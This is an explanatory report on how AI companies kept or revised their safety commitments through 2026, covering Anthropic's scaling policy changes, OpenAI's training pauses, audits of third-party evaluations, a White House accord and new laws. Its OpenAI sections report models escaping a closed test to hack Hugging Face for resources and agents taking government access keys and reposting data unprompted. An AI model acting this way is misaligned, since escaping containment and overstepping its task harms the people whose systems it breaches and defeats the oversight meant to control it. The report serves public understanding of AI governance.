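In October 2024 Anthropic admitted some small lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that neither lapse made its models noticeably less safe. Its new policy extended the time between tests from three months to six, which made it easier to comply. Still, the public knows about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them.

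### What version 3.0 took out

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
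| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a separate threshold |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A public report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A published list of specific goals, which are not binding |

Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival that had better safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost. Outside experts would review its risk reports, but only in narrow circumstances.

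Anthropic's main reason was that it could not make AI safe by being the only company to pause. If it paused for a year while three competitors carried on, the world would face much the same dangerous models, built by companies that Anthropic considers less careful. Anthropic would also lose much of its ability to do safety research on the best models. It had foreseen this problem in 2023 but had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time it mattered. Anthropic wrote that by 2026 governments cared more about competitiveness and growth.

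Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such studies finish. Some of the safeguards might also be more than any single company could achieve. The research institute RAND had judged its own highest standard of security "currently not possible".

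Finally, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The timing of the rewrite shows that this problem was real. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to establish and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

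### Was it ever a promise?

Many people had understood the commitment to pause as binding, and some complained that Anthropic had made it sound firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and did not correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied" commitments to pause. Others reply that the old commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests.

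Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot.

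Williams and Freund also describe what was lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under that promise, releasing a dangerous model would have caused a scandal and perhaps an official investigation, while pausing might have drawn governments' attention. A report that calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway would have much less effect. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's original policy will copy this change without adding anything in return.

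Competition doesn't fully explain which promises Anthropic kept. In the same week, it risked a lot of revenue by refusing to drop its two limits on military use, even though competitors could supply the Pentagon without those limits. Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for long, and it presumably valued that place even more than the revenue.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company can. Under version 3.2, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

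Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, came out about six months after the first one. In October, the company met a goal it had set for January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. But Anthropic chose these goals and judges whether it has met them. The August report includes a second opinion on one of its risk assessments, but that opinion comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude.

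### OpenAI slows down Astra

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promised to hold back if its models became too dangerous, and in the summer of 2026 it had to decide whether to keep that promise. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

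In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, got out of a closed test and onto the internet, where they hacked into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for models and data that would help them complete the test.

A few weeks later OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, another model then in development, which had played no part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

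On 18 August OpenAI went further. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI's pause in some AI training is the clearest case so far of an AI company following its framework when that meant delaying something valuable. OpenAI also acted on preliminary tests of Astra, without waiting to be sure. In February, Anthropic had cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to change its policy, although it said it had applied the relevant safeguards in doubtful cases. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to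 ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

It is less certain how much credit the framework deserves for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as reasons. The attack was such a large public embarrassment that OpenAI might have paused even without a framework. The pause also lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. The company does not seem to have published what the pause cost.

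Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, though OpenAI apparently did not use this exception. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, and conclude that the change would not add much to the overall danger. It would also have to stay more careful than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching its competitors, but if the rival had hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet them, as long as it judged that little extra harm would follow.

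A second pause came in September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, they found access keys for government data, though they collected only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which nobody had told them to do. Within hours, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing OpenAI to slow down, but President Trump was not, and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

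### A pause that no policy required

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their security and behaviour. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

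Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The current policy doesn't seem to have required it either, so it can't count as a kept promise. But it shows that a company may restrain itself without having promised to, and that Williams and Freund may have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would ever pause.

The pause may have cost Anthropic little. The company had gone public that month, and its share price rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A rise on one morning could have other causes, but investors did not panic over a six-week delay. Anthropic also stood to gain by answering its critics. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

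Their main complaint was that Anthropic was using AI to build better AI, which could then build something better still. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would limit this. Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, without being sure that other companies will do the same. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei suggested for all companies.

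Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. The dispute with the Pentagon supports this. Outsiders can seldom check the claim for most other decisions, because they would need to know what the company expected to earn.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The first White House commitment included testing by outsiders, which does little good if the company ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and independent testing organisations on advanced models. The reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, contained 1,120 separate findings.

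The researchers identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards, judged by the companies' own frameworks, and 179 of these met the researchers' definition of a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public statement in which the company linked the finding to a specific and adequate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

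The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company might fix a reported weakness in the next version without mentioning the report, and it has legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. Like Wang and colleagues, the Belfer researchers could count only what companies made public. But users of these models have the same problem, because they can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a weakness or did nothing.

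In industries such as food, energy and transport, official bodies can often follow up a finding and check that the company has fixed the fault. The Belfer researchers want similar procedures for AI, with a duty for companies to respond and a later check that they have fixed the problem. None of the 2023 White House commitments included such procedures.

### Six companies agree to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new accord with President Trump at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the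 new accord.

The companies that signed the accord to "self-police" AI development agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

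The accord set no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with a government task force in early December.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
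| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but the earlier promise to "empower" safety teams didn't specify how much was enough. However, the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the most important step, which is finishing the audits. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Each company will write its own standards, so it could pass easily by making them undemanding.

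### Which promises have become law

Some of the voluntary promises now have legal force. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a powerful new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

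The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. From August 2026, regulators can fine companies that break these rules. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, although each company still decides what counts as acceptable.

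Public reporting has therefore gone furthest from voluntary promise to legal requirement, and in Europe testing and security have followed. The companies helped bring this about. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like its own within months, and that lawmakers then drew on them. A voluntary policy can thus shape laws even if the company that wrote it later weakens it.

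SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its safety framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nearly two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 does not require outside audits either, so the promise to hire auditors by 31 December remains voluntary.
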